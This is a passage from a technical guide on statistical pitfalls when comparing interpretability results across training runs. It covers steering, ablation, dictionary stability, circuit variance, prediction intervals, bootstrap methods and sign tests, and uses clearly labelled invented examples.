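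4. **Confirm that the mechanism has formed.** The direction must correctly classify, say, 90 percent of sentences with the other 10 selection nouns. A search always returns a best match, even in a run with nothing to find, and effects measured before a mechanism forms can have the opposite sign. Runs that fail the check belong in the results as runs without a detectable mechanism.
5. **Measure the effect on the held-out targets.** The researcher adds the vector and records the change in the plural verb's logit minus the singular verb's. Nothing about the vector changes after this point.

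For an attention head, the definition could be an attention pattern, as in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, with a minimum score for step 4. Choosing the head whose ablation does the most damage would make the definition circular again. Even if no head in a layer of 12 had any true effect, ablating the chosen head would appear to do damage unless noise pushed all 12 measurements in the other direction, which would happen in about 1 in 4,096 cases.

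### How the choice of orientation can hide a reversal

These invented effects for six runs show what happens when a researcher chooses each vector's orientation on the held-out targets instead of fixing it in advance:

| Run | Orientation fixed in advance | Orientation chosen on the held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
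| 6 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average | 0.00 | +0.43 |

The second method would make every run's effect positive even if the mechanism did nothing. If each run's measured effect were pure noise with a standard error of 0.1, this method would give an average of about +0.08.

Choosing a vector's orientation by its effect on the selection items removes the bias caused by noise, but it still hides real reversals. If the plural-pointing vector in run 4 consistently favours singular verbs, it will do so on the selection items too, so the researcher will flip it and measure a positive effect on the held-out items. This is acceptable for a claim that some direction controls the verb, but not for a claim about the sign of the effect.

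### Dictionary features vary within one model

Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because the dictionary has its own training seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with 131,000 features on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the dictionary's seed. They found that 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. None of this variation came from the language model's own training, since the model was the same each time.

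Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear. They counted a feature as present in another dictionary if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any. The 75 and 30 percent figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they don't give a general rate. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that the share of features that persist is often below 50 percent.

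Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often represented surface details, such as word fragments. As a group, though, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. The dictionaries had divided this shared region along different axes, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale.

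A feature that seems to be missing from a second run of the language model may be missing only from the dictionary trained on that run. To check, a researcher can train several dictionaries on each run. If the feature appears in 75 percent of the dictionaries for run A and 70 percent of those for run B, its absence from one dictionary is little evidence that the runs differ. If it appears in 95 percent for run A and none for run B, the runs probably do differ, provided the researcher first rotated the runs into the same coordinates. Barez and colleagues recommend routinely reporting stability across dictionary seeds.

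### Approximations with the wrong sign

Ablating every component of a large model takes a long time, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient is the rate at which a score changes as an activation changes slightly. Attribution patching estimates the effect of an ablation by multiplying the gradient by the full change the ablation would make to the activation. The estimate is accurate if the score changes linearly with the activation.

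Training makes that unlikely when the score is the loss, because it pushes the loss towards a minimum, where the curve bends. Suppose that the loss depends on one activation x as (x − 1)². In run A, x is 1.1, and in run B it is 0.9. Ablation sets x to 0:

| Run | Gradient | Change in x | Estimated effect on loss | True effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.22 | +0.99 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.18 | +0.99 |

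The true effects are identical, but the estimates have opposite signs because the two runs stopped on different sides of the minimum.

McCann compared such estimates with real ablations in five runs of a toy model trained to check brackets. Across the ten components of each run, the correlations between estimated and measured effects were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585. With ten components, a correlation must be at least about 0.63 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, and only −0.632 barely meets that threshold. The estimates were close to useless, but there is little evidence that they consistently tended to run opposite to the measured effects. In a 70M Pythia run, the correlation across six layers was 0.05.

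Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from the original activation to the ablated one, gave correlations with the ablation effects above 0.9995 in all five toy runs and 0.98 in the Pythia run. In the example, the average gradient for run A is −0.9, and −0.9 × −1.1 gives the correct +0.99. McCann points out that this agreement is a mathematical identity, since with enough steps along the path the method must reproduce the ablation effect. The agreement shows that the calculation is correct but adds no independent evidence about the mechanism. When comparing runs, gradients are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the reported effects should come from real ablations.

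### Effects that the intervention creates

A real intervention can mislead too, by pushing the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. They then searched for directions that switched the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". When the pathways were of a kind that produces unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the successful switches on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathways.

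Because the pathways were artificial, these figures show what can happen but not how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in single neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, about 30 percent did so in one test, where the search had to avoid the direction the model normally uses. The check can also miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

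If an effect's sign depends on the kind of intervention, the sign may be an artefact. For example, if replacing a head's output with zero raises the score in one run but replacing it with its average lowers the score, the reversal may come from zero being an unnatural output for that head. Similarly, if a steering vector's effect changes sign only at high strength, the reversal may come from the strength of the intervention.

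### Unlucky controls

Researchers often compare a candidate set of heads with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, to check that the effect isn't just general damage. One random set may not be typical. Xu used a single draw for each control, then repeated one of the comparisons with eight more draws in three openly released models. The score was accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence:

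| Model | No ablation | Original control | Average of eight new draws | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy by 32 points, while removing another lowered it by more than 3 points. Xu tested several explanations for the large rise, but the evidence didn't support any of them.

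Subtracting such a control can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose that ablating the candidate heads raises the score by 3 points in each of two runs. If ablating the single control raises it by 1 point in the first run and 6 in the second, the corrected effects are +2 and −3, even though ablating the candidates had the same effect in both runs. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect and considers one adequate otherwise. For comparisons across runs, several draws in every run are safer, because a single draw doesn't show how much the control effect varies between draws.

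### Circuits vary within one model

Automated methods search for a whole circuit by scoring every connection (edge) between components and keeping the highest-scoring edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the results vary when the model stays the same. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. When the effect was estimated from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

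If scores follow a normal distribution, an edge with an average score of 0.10 has the opposite sign to its average on about 2 percent of prompts when the standard deviation is 0.05, and on about 20 percent when it is 0.12. Averaging over many prompts makes the sign of one edge reliable, but the circuit also depends on a cut-off, and small changes in the data can add or remove edges close to it.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 percent of edges shared.

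Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one such change reduced the overlap index to 0.086 on a year-comparison task. The two circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36, and they shared only three edges. On the Mary-and-John task, another pair shared a single edge, but those circuits gave a different answer from the full model on roughly 70 percent of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's answers well.

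The wording of the test sentences can matter as much as the method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between them. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one sentence into another to make the model favour plural verbs, but it favoured singular verbs instead. The sign changed within a single model, so two runs tested on different templates could show opposite effects even if the models were internally identical.

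Méloux and colleagues found much higher overlap after paraphrasing, with an average index of 0.799, but they didn't paraphrase the verb task. They also averaged scores over a whole set of prompts before choosing a circuit, which may hide differences between templates. Wu and colleagues instead chose a circuit for each sentence. A comparison across runs should use the same prompts, settings and cut-off, and report results by template.

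Dividing by a small number can also produce extreme values. A common score for a circuit divides the change in output it produces by the change the full model produces. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found an error of 0.267 with 31 edges but around 80 with a larger circuit. The extreme errors tended to occur where the full model's change was close to zero. In rare cases that change was negative, which reverses the sign of the ratio. For example, an effect of −0.3 becomes −3 when divided by +0.1 and +3 when divided by −0.1. A reversal in a scaled effect should therefore count as real only if the raw effect also reverses.

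### What to check before calling it a difference between runs

Suppose ablating the matched head lowers the score in eight runs and raises it in the ninth. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. The researcher should also apply them to at least one of the other eight runs, so that the unusual run isn't the only one checked.

1. Repeat the measurement on new prompts with the same templates, using real ablations and unscaled effects. If the sign changes, there were too few prompts or the effect is close to zero.
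2. Change the ablation method, for instance from zero to the average activation, or to an activation from another prompt. A reversal that appears with only one method may be a product of that method.
3. Redraw the random controls at least five times. The effect in the ninth run should lie outside the range of its own controls.
4. Measure the neighbouring checkpoints, and find the mechanism again at each of them. Coordinates drift within a run: in one 70M Pythia run, a dictionary from step 3,000 scored −0.86 on the activations at step 143,000 and +0.73 after McCann fitted a rotation. If the sign flips between neighbouring checkpoints, the run has no settled sign to report.
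5. If the reversal survives all of this, and the head passed the same matching test as in the other runs, report it as a difference between runs.

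## Confidence and prediction intervals over seeds

Researchers can calculate two intervals from the seed-level means. A confidence interval for the mean gives a range for the average effect over all the runs a recipe could produce, and a prediction interval gives a range for the effect in one further run. The average effect can be clearly positive even when the effect in the next run could easily be negative.

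An invented data set shows the difference. Researchers steer nine runs at each of three model sizes along a singular-to-plural direction. They measure how far this shifts the log-odds towards the plural verb, using the same 20 held-out nouns in every run. The seed-level means, sorted from highest to lowest, are:

| Model | Seed-level means | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.8 | 0.20 | 0.566 |
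| Medium | 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.543 |
| Large | 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.097 |

As in the earlier planning example, the target variance is 0.2304, and the variance specific to one noun in one run, including measurement noise, is 0.1296. Within a run, the effects on single nouns therefore have a variance of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

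### The average over runs

The usual interval for an average of S runs is the t interval:

average ± t × s/√S

Here s is the standard deviation of the seed-level means. For the small model, the calculation has four steps:

1. The nine means add up to 1.8, so the average is 0.20.
2. The squared distances from the average add up to 2.56. Dividing by S − 1 = 8 gives a variance of 0.32, so s is 0.566.
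3. Dividing s by √9 gives a standard error of 0.189.
4. For nine runs and 95 percent confidence, t is 2.306. Multiplying it by the standard error gives a margin of 0.435.

The interval runs from −0.23 to 0.63. The same steps give 0.08 to 0.92 for the medium model and 0.28 to 0.42 for the large one.

Many researchers use 1.96 in place of t, which is correct only if they know the true standard deviation. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, measured how much this matters by simulating 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios. A random-effects meta-analysis combines the results of several studies and assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, just as it may differ from run to run. When the studies were equally precise and their true effects differed greatly, intervals based on 1.96 contained the true average 82 percent of the time with three studies,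 88 percent with five and 92 percent with ten. A corrected method, which for equally precise runs is the same as the t interval, stayed close to 95 percent throughout.

The small model's interval includes zero even though steering has a strong effect in individual runs. The effect is 0.9 in one run and −0.8 in another. With 20 nouns, the standard error for a single run is 0.6/√20, or about 0.13, so both effects are about six standard errors or more from zero. Because they have opposite signs, they mostly cancel when averaged.

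Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that the standard test of the average cannot distinguish effects that vary around zero from no effect at all. They also invented 80 studies whose effects varied widely in size and direction, but whose average and its standard error were identical to those of eight real trials that agreed closely with one another. A reader who saw only the average and its confidence interval could not tell the two sets of results apart.

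### Counting every measurement as independent

Nine runs and 20 nouns give 180 measurements for the small model. Treating these measurements as independent is pseudoreplication, and it gives a standard error of about 0.06 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.32, which wrongly excludes zero.

The same error appears in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. Hoque and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. With seed 42, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples reduced the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9 to 3.9 percent. They resampled the test items and got a 95 percent interval for the change of −2.0 to −0.1 percentage points, which excludes zero.

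They then retrained the model with three new seeds at each training-set size, keeping the training examples fixed. The average error rate was 3.97 percent with 2,000 examples and 4.03 percent with 2,348, so the improvement had disappeared. A larger increase, from 2,000 to 2,600 examples, had reduced the error rate by 1.4 points with seed 42. With the new seeds, it changed the rate by −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 points. A t interval over these three changes runs from −0.8 to +1.0 points.

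The original interval supported a claim about only the two finished models. Three new seeds also don't settle the broader question of what effect more training data has. As Hoque and Hossain acknowledge, so few seeds can rule out only large effects, and the t interval still includes an improvement of half a point.

### The next run

The prediction interval for the seed-level mean of one further run, measured on the same nouns, is

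average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/S)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new run's variation around the average, and 1/S for the uncertainty about the average itself. For the small model, the margin is 2.306 × 0.566 × 1.054, or 1.375.

| Model | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval | Expected share of runs below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.23 to 0.63 | −1.18 to 1.58 | 37% |
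| Medium | 0.08 to 0.92 | −0.82 to 1.82 | 20% |
| Large | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.59 | 0.4% |

In the medium model, the average effect is clearly positive, but the prediction interval extends well below zero. A developer who retrains this model should expect steering to have the opposite of its intended effect in about one run in five. If the true average and standard deviation were exactly 0.50 and 0.543, the prediction interval would still run from −0.56 to 1.56, even with unlimited seeds.

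The large model has a smaller average effect than the medium one, but it is the only one of the three for which the data support a prediction about the sign. A developer who wants to reuse an intervention after retraining may prefer a dependable effect of 0.35 to an average effect of 0.50 that sometimes reverses.

The last column of the table follows *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025), which recommends reporting the expected share of effects beyond a threshold that matters in practice. For the medium model, s × √(1 + 1/S) is 0.573, so zero lies 0.50/0.573 = 0.87 of these units below the average. A t distribution with eight degrees of freedom has 20 percent of its area below −0.87, so the expected share of runs with a negative effect is 20 percent. The same calculation works for other thresholds, such as 0.2 if a steering effect smaller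 than that is useless to the developer.

Medical researchers often see the medium model's pattern. Across 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, Higgins and colleagues estimated that the average difference from healthy people was between 0.19 and 0.53 standard deviations. Their prediction interval for a new study included zero, running from −0.01 to 0.74. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) argue in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* that researchers should always report this interval because it is easier to interpret than a variance.

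### Which formula to use

Meta-analysts use a slightly different formula, because they usually want to predict the true effect in a new study and not its measured value:

average ± t × √(between-study variance + squared standard error of the average)

As a compromise, Higgins and colleagues proposed basing the prediction interval on a t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this choice as ad hoc. Siemens and colleagues subtract only one, so that the prediction interval equals the confidence interval when the estimated variance between studies is zero. With nine runs, the critical values for a 95% interval are 2.365 and 2.306, so the choice hardly matters.

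The difference between true and measured effects can matter more. In the large model, much of the variation between the seed-level means is measurement noise, and the meta-analytic formula with a multiplier of 2.365 gives an interval of only 0.20 to 0.50. But Partlett and Riley found that such intervals are too narrow when noise is large compared with the true differences. In simulations with about twice as much noise as true variation, close to the ratio in the large model, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the new effect 90 percent of the time with seven studies and 87 percent with ten. The simpler formula based on the seed-level means avoids this problem because it predicts a measured value and doesn't need a separate estimate of the noise.

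Even a correct formula for a 95 percent prediction interval guarantees 95 percent coverage only on average over many repetitions of the whole study. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated how much of the distribution of true effects each interval covers. In one scenario with five studies, the method that best achieved the 95 percent average produced intervals that covered more than 99 percent of true effects about 60 percent of the time. A few intervals that covered only 20 to 60 percent brought the average down.

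Coverage varies less from interval to interval with nine runs, but the variation still matters. If effects follow a normal distribution, the typical interval from the simpler formula covers about 97 percent of future runs, but about one interval in ten covers less than 87 percent. A researcher cannot tell from the data which kind they have. It is therefore safer to write that the method captures the next run 95 percent of the time than that 95 percent of future runs will fall between −0.82 and 1.82.

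### New targets as well as new runs

All these intervals apply only to the 20 nouns tested. For a claim about nouns in general, the crossed variance formula adds the target variance divided by the number of targets, here 0.2304/20 = 0.0115. This raises the variance of the large model's average from 0.0010 to 0.0126, and the standard error from 0.032 to 0.112.

The value of t also changes because the 20 nouns now contribute most of the uncertainty. The standard Satterthwaite approximation weights the degrees of freedom of the runs and the nouns by how much uncertainty each contributes. It gives about 20 degrees of freedom and a t of 2.09.

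| Model | Interval for these 20 nouns | Interval for nouns in general |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.23 to 0.63 | −0.27 to 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Large | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.58 |

The intervals for the small and medium models barely change, because most of their uncertainty comes from differences between runs, but the large model's interval becomes three times as wide.

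Whether to add seeds or nouns therefore depends on the model. Doubling the number of seeds would reduce the large model's standard error only from 0.112 to 0.110. Measuring 100 nouns in the existing nine runs would reduce it to 0.053 and narrow the interval to [0.25, 0.45], without new training. For the small model, adding seeds would help far more than adding nouns.

### How much the runs really differ

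Subtracting measurement noise from the variance of the seed-level means leaves the between-seed variance.

When every run uses the same target nouns, the variance between nouns is not part of this noise. The noise comes only from the variance specific to one noun in one run, which averaging over 20 nouns reduces to 0.1296/20 = 0.0065. To estimate the 0.1296 from data, the researcher subtracts the run's average and the noun's average from each measurement and adds back the overall average. The estimate is the sum of the squared remainders divided by (9 − 1) × (20 − 1) = 152. If each run had its own list of nouns, the noise would include both variances and equal 0.36/20 = 0.018.

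Cochran's Q tests whether noise alone could explain the differences between runs. *From review to synthesis*, a guide to meta-analysis, gives the general formula, which for equally precise runs becomes

Q = Σ (seed-level mean − average)² / noise variance

If all the runs had the same true effect, Q would be about S − 1 on average, which is 8 here. The statistic I² turns the excess into a proportion:

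I² = (Q − (S − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative

| Model | Q | I² | Between-seed variance | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 395 | 98% | 0.314 | 0.56 |
| Medium | 364 | 98% | 0.289 | 0.54 |
| Large | 11.6 | 31% | 0.003 | 0.05 |

For the large model, p is 0.17, so noise alone could explain the differences between its runs. But a test with few runs can easily miss real differences. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* makes the same point about medicine, where a typical meta-analysis has only three to seven studies and researchers can seldom say definitively how much the effects vary.

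Meta-analysis software usually requires a standard error for each run. If a researcher enters 0.6/√20 = 0.134, that standard error includes the variation that all the runs share. For the large model, this reduces Q to 4.2 and both I² and the between-seed variance to zero, so real differences between the runs would disappear from the results.

I² is the share of the observed variance that is not noise, so it rises whenever the measurements become more precise. This makes it easy to misread as a measure of how much the effects differ. If the researchers measured 2,000 nouns in the large model and the runs stayed the same, I² would rise from 31 to 98 percent, matching the medium model, whose runs differ ten times as much. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, simulated larger and larger studies based on a real meta-analysis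 and found that I² rose to nearly 100 percent, while the estimated variance between studies stayed the same on average.

I² also doesn't show whether effects differ in sign. It is 98 percent in the small model, where a third of the runs have negative effects, and would still be 98 percent if every effect were 10 units higher. According to *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, there is no theoretical basis for calling variation high when I² exceeds a fixed value, such as 50 percent. The square root of the between-seed variance is more useful because it has the same units as the effect. In the medium model, a typical run differs from the average effect by 0.54, which is more than the average effect.

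Nine runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For the small model, a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of the seed-level means runs from 0.38 to 1.08. These endpoints are the square roots of 2.56/17.5 and 2.56/2.18, where 2.56 is the sum of squares and 17.5 and 2.18 are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom.

### Resampling the runs

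The bootstrap, an alternative to the t interval, doesn't assume a normal distribution. The researcher draws nine seed-level means at random from the nine observed, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap as the default for most computing experiments, if the researcher resamples whole runs and not the measurements inside them.

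With few runs, the interval is too narrow. For the small model, it runs from about −0.16 to 0.53, which is a fifth narrower than the t interval. Resampled runs vary less than new runs would, because they can only repeat values already seen. The method also makes no allowance for the uncertainty about the standard deviation, which is the reason for using 2.306 instead of 1.96. If effects follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95 percent bootstrap interval contains the true average about this often:

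| Runs | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 25 | 93% |

With three runs, a 95 percent percentile bootstrap interval extends from the lowest observed effect to the highest. This is because the chance of drawing the lowest value three times is 1/27, or 3.7 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent that the method cuts off at each end. Three positive effects therefore always give an interval that excludes zero, however small or scattered they are. Krishnamachari advises using the t interval instead when there are fewer than about eight runs and the effects look roughly normal.

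Economists have a similar problem when their data come from only a few regions or schools. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to such data, describes the wild bootstrap, which keeps every group and randomly reverses the signs of all the deviations within a group together. If each training run is a group, nine runs give 2⁹ = 512 patterns of signs, enough for a useful test, but three runs give only eight, which is too few.

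### Resampling runs and targets together

A bootstrap over runs alone treats the targets as fixed. Sellam and colleagues developed the multi-bootstrap to include both sources of uncertainty. For the steering example, each repetition has three steps:

1. Draw nine runs from the nine observed, allowing repeats.
2. Separately, draw 20 nouns from the 20 observed, allowing repeats.
3. Average the effects of all the drawn runs on all the drawn nouns.

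Every drawn run has to be measured on the same drawn nouns, to preserve the effect of a noun that is unusual in all the runs. When an experiment compares models before and after a change, the two versions of each run also have to be drawn together. A steering or ablation effect already meets this second requirement because it is a difference within one run.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each. One continued training the existing models for a while on text with swapped pronouns, such as "she" for "he". The other trained new models on such text from the start. The bias score measured how closely a model's associations between pronouns and 60 occupations followed real employment statistics. Training from the start appeared to reduce bias further, by 0.06 to 0.07, but the strength of the evidence depended on what they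 resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear improvement. That conclusion would have been justified for those 60 occupations, but not for occupations in general.

Leaving out the seeds causes the opposite error. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, not language models, on data from home sensors to test whether longer records changed how much the networks learned about recent behaviour. They used five seeds. In one comparison across households, the effect was +0.0037. Averaging over the seeds first and resampling only households gave an interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075. Resampling both households and seeds gave an interval from −0.0031 to +0.0128, and they reported the result as null.

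In general, leaving seeds out of the resampling made the intervals only about a fifth narrower. But that was enough to matter for an effect so close to zero, and in this comparison including the seeds more than doubled the interval's width. Two larger effects, −0.0211 and −0.0170, stayed clearly negative with the wider intervals. With only five seeds to resample, even the wider intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

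Like the ordinary bootstrap, the multi-bootstrap works poorly with few runs. The proof that it works applies when the numbers of runs and test examples both grow large. Sellam and colleagues had 25 runs. A study with nine should use the t interval, and widen it if the claim extends to new targets.

### When the runs form two clusters

Every interval so far summarises the runs by their average and standard deviation, which is misleading if the runs have learned different mechanisms. Suppose five of nine runs have an effect of 0.68 and the other four have an effect of −0.40. The average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.57, as in the small model, so the confidence and prediction intervals are practically the same as that model's.

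But the two sets of runs support different conclusions. In the small model, effects are spread fairly evenly from −0.8 to 0.9. In the clustered set, no run has an effect near the average, and there is no evidence that a run could reach 1.58 or −1.18, the ends of the prediction interval. A better summary of the clustered set gives each cluster's number of runs and typical effect. The researcher can then look for what separates the clusters, such as which of two rules a run has learned.

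In simulations, Mátrai and colleagues found that prediction intervals covered about as many new effects when the true effects had two peaks as when they followed a normal distribution. An interval with this coverage can still describe two-peaked effects poorly, because it is wide enough to include both clusters and the empty space between them.

The more serious failure occurs when all nine runs come from the same cluster, which can easily happen if the other cluster is small. Even if a tenth of all runs had an effect of −0.5, the large model's interval could still be 0.11 to 0.59. The calculation assumes that unseen runs follow the same normal distribution as the observed ones, and nine runs are too few to confirm this.

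A researcher who doesn't want to assume a shape for the distribution of effects can make a weaker claim. If the runs are independent and ties are negligible, the next run has a (S − 1)/(S + 1) chance of falling between the lowest and highest of S observed runs. For nine runs this is 80 percent, so the 80 percent prediction interval for the large model is 0.20 to 0.50. Reaching 95 percent takes 39 runs. Higgins and colleagues also mention Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 95 percent of effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average, but they consider the resulting intervals impractically wide. For the large model, the interval would be −0.08 to 0.78 even if 0.35 and 0.097 were the exact average and standard deviation, so it would not rule out a negative effect in the next run.

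A plot with one point per run, a line at zero and the two intervals beside it takes little space and shows clusters and outliers that the intervals don't show. Each point should have an error bar for measurement noise, because noise makes the points more spread out than the true effects. Noise accounts for only 2 percent of the variance between points in the small model, but 69 percent in the large model.

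## Sign tests over seeds and held-out targets

The sign test checks whether positive effects are more common than negative ones among the runs of a recipe. It uses only the sign of each seed-level mean, so it doesn't require the effects to follow a normal distribution. But with few runs, the result can be significant only if nearly all of them have effects of the same sign.

### The exact test

The null hypothesis is that a new run is as likely to have a positive effect as a negative one. If this is true and the runs are independent, the number of positive runs follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in S tosses of a fair coin. Let k be the number of runs with the more common sign. The two-sided p-value is

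p = 2 × [C(S, k) + C(S, k + 1) + … + C(S, S)] / 2^S

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from S. In the invented steering data, seven of the nine medium-model runs had a positive effect. There are 36 ways to get exactly seven positive runs, nine ways to get eight and one way to get nine, so p = 2 × 46/512 = 0.18.

| Runs with the more common sign | Two-sided p-value |
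|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.031 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.004 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.039 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.18 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.51 |

A two-sided sign test on five runs cannot reach significance at the 5 percent level, even if all five effects have the same sign. With nine runs, at least eight must have the same sign. Of the three invented models, only the large one meets this threshold, with a positive effect in all nine runs. The small model has a positive effect in six.

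*one sample sign tests*, a set of notes on the method, links the test's low power to the fact that it assumes only independent observations. If 80 percent of a recipe's runs have a positive effect, a study with nine runs will get a significant result only 44 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 20 runs.

The test also ignores the size of each effect. In the small model, a run with an effect of 0.1 counts as much as one with 0.9, even though measurement noise could easily have flipped the sign of the smaller effect.

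If we count only the runs whose effects are individually significant, the count depends on how precisely each effect was measured. With 20 nouns, seven of the nine large-model effects are significantly different from zero. If the researchers had measured the same effects on only five nouns, none would be significant. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this kind of counting unacceptable in reviews of medical studies.

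### Effects of exactly zero

An effect can be exactly zero if the score is coarse, as accuracy on a few prompts is. The usual rule, given in a handout from McGill University, is to leave zeros out and reduce the number of observations accordingly.

A sign test that drops zero differences only compares how common positive and negative differences are. In an example from the University of Minnesota's *General Instructions*, 25 non-zero differences give p = 0.00046. Adding a million zeros leaves the p-value unchanged, even though the treatment then makes no difference in almost every case.

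Suppose ablating a head has a positive effect in six runs and exactly zero effect in the other three. Leaving out the zeros gives six of six and p = 0.031, but the share of positive runs is still six of nine. A researcher should report the number of positive, negative and zero effects. If very small effects don't matter in practice, the researcher can count any effect within a fixed distance of zero as zero, but has to choose that distance before seeing the results.

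### Five seeds that all agree

A study of verb grammar shows what five seeds can and can't establish. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books". According to the theory of statistical preemption, they learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first in situations where the second would also make sense.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences that varied in how often each form appeared. The score was the surprisal of the less usual form minus that of the usual one, in bits per word. Surprisal is higher for words to which the model assigns lower probability, so a positive effect means fine-tuning strengthened the model's preference for the usual form.

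| Fine-tuning data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form made three times as frequent | +0.76 | +0.68 | +0.84 | +0.71 | +0.66 | 0.0625 |
| Both forms made equally frequent | −0.47 | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.38 | 0.0625 |
| Less usual form made three times as frequent | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.26 | 0.0625 |
| Balanced data for control verbs | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 | 0.375 |

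All five seeds have effects with the predicted sign in each of the first three rows, but the sign test does not reach the 5 percent level in any of them. It would give the same p-value for the first row if all five effects were +0.01. A t-test on that row uses the sizes of the effects and gives p of about 0.00002, because their average of 0.73 is ten times their standard deviation.

For the first row, Guo and colleagues report p < 0.001 from a t-test with nine degrees of freedom, which fits a test over the ten verbs rather than the five seeds. The test therefore supports a claim about other verbs, and the agreement between seeds supports a claim about other fine-tuning runs. Because every run started from the same GPT-2 model, neither result shows what would happen if GPT-2 itself were trained from another seed.

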